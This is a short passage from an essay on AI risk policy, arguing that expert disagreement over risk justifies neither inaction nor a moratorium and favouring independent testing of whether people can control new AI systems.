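Divided opinion therefore does not justify doing nothing until the experts agree. Nor does it justify a moratorium on AI development, because the case for such a costly measure depends on the disputed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this in his comment at AI Snake Oil but asked that the policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Independent testing of whether people can control new systems would probably meet both conditions. A moratorium could fail the first, and leaving companies to decide for themselves could fail the second.
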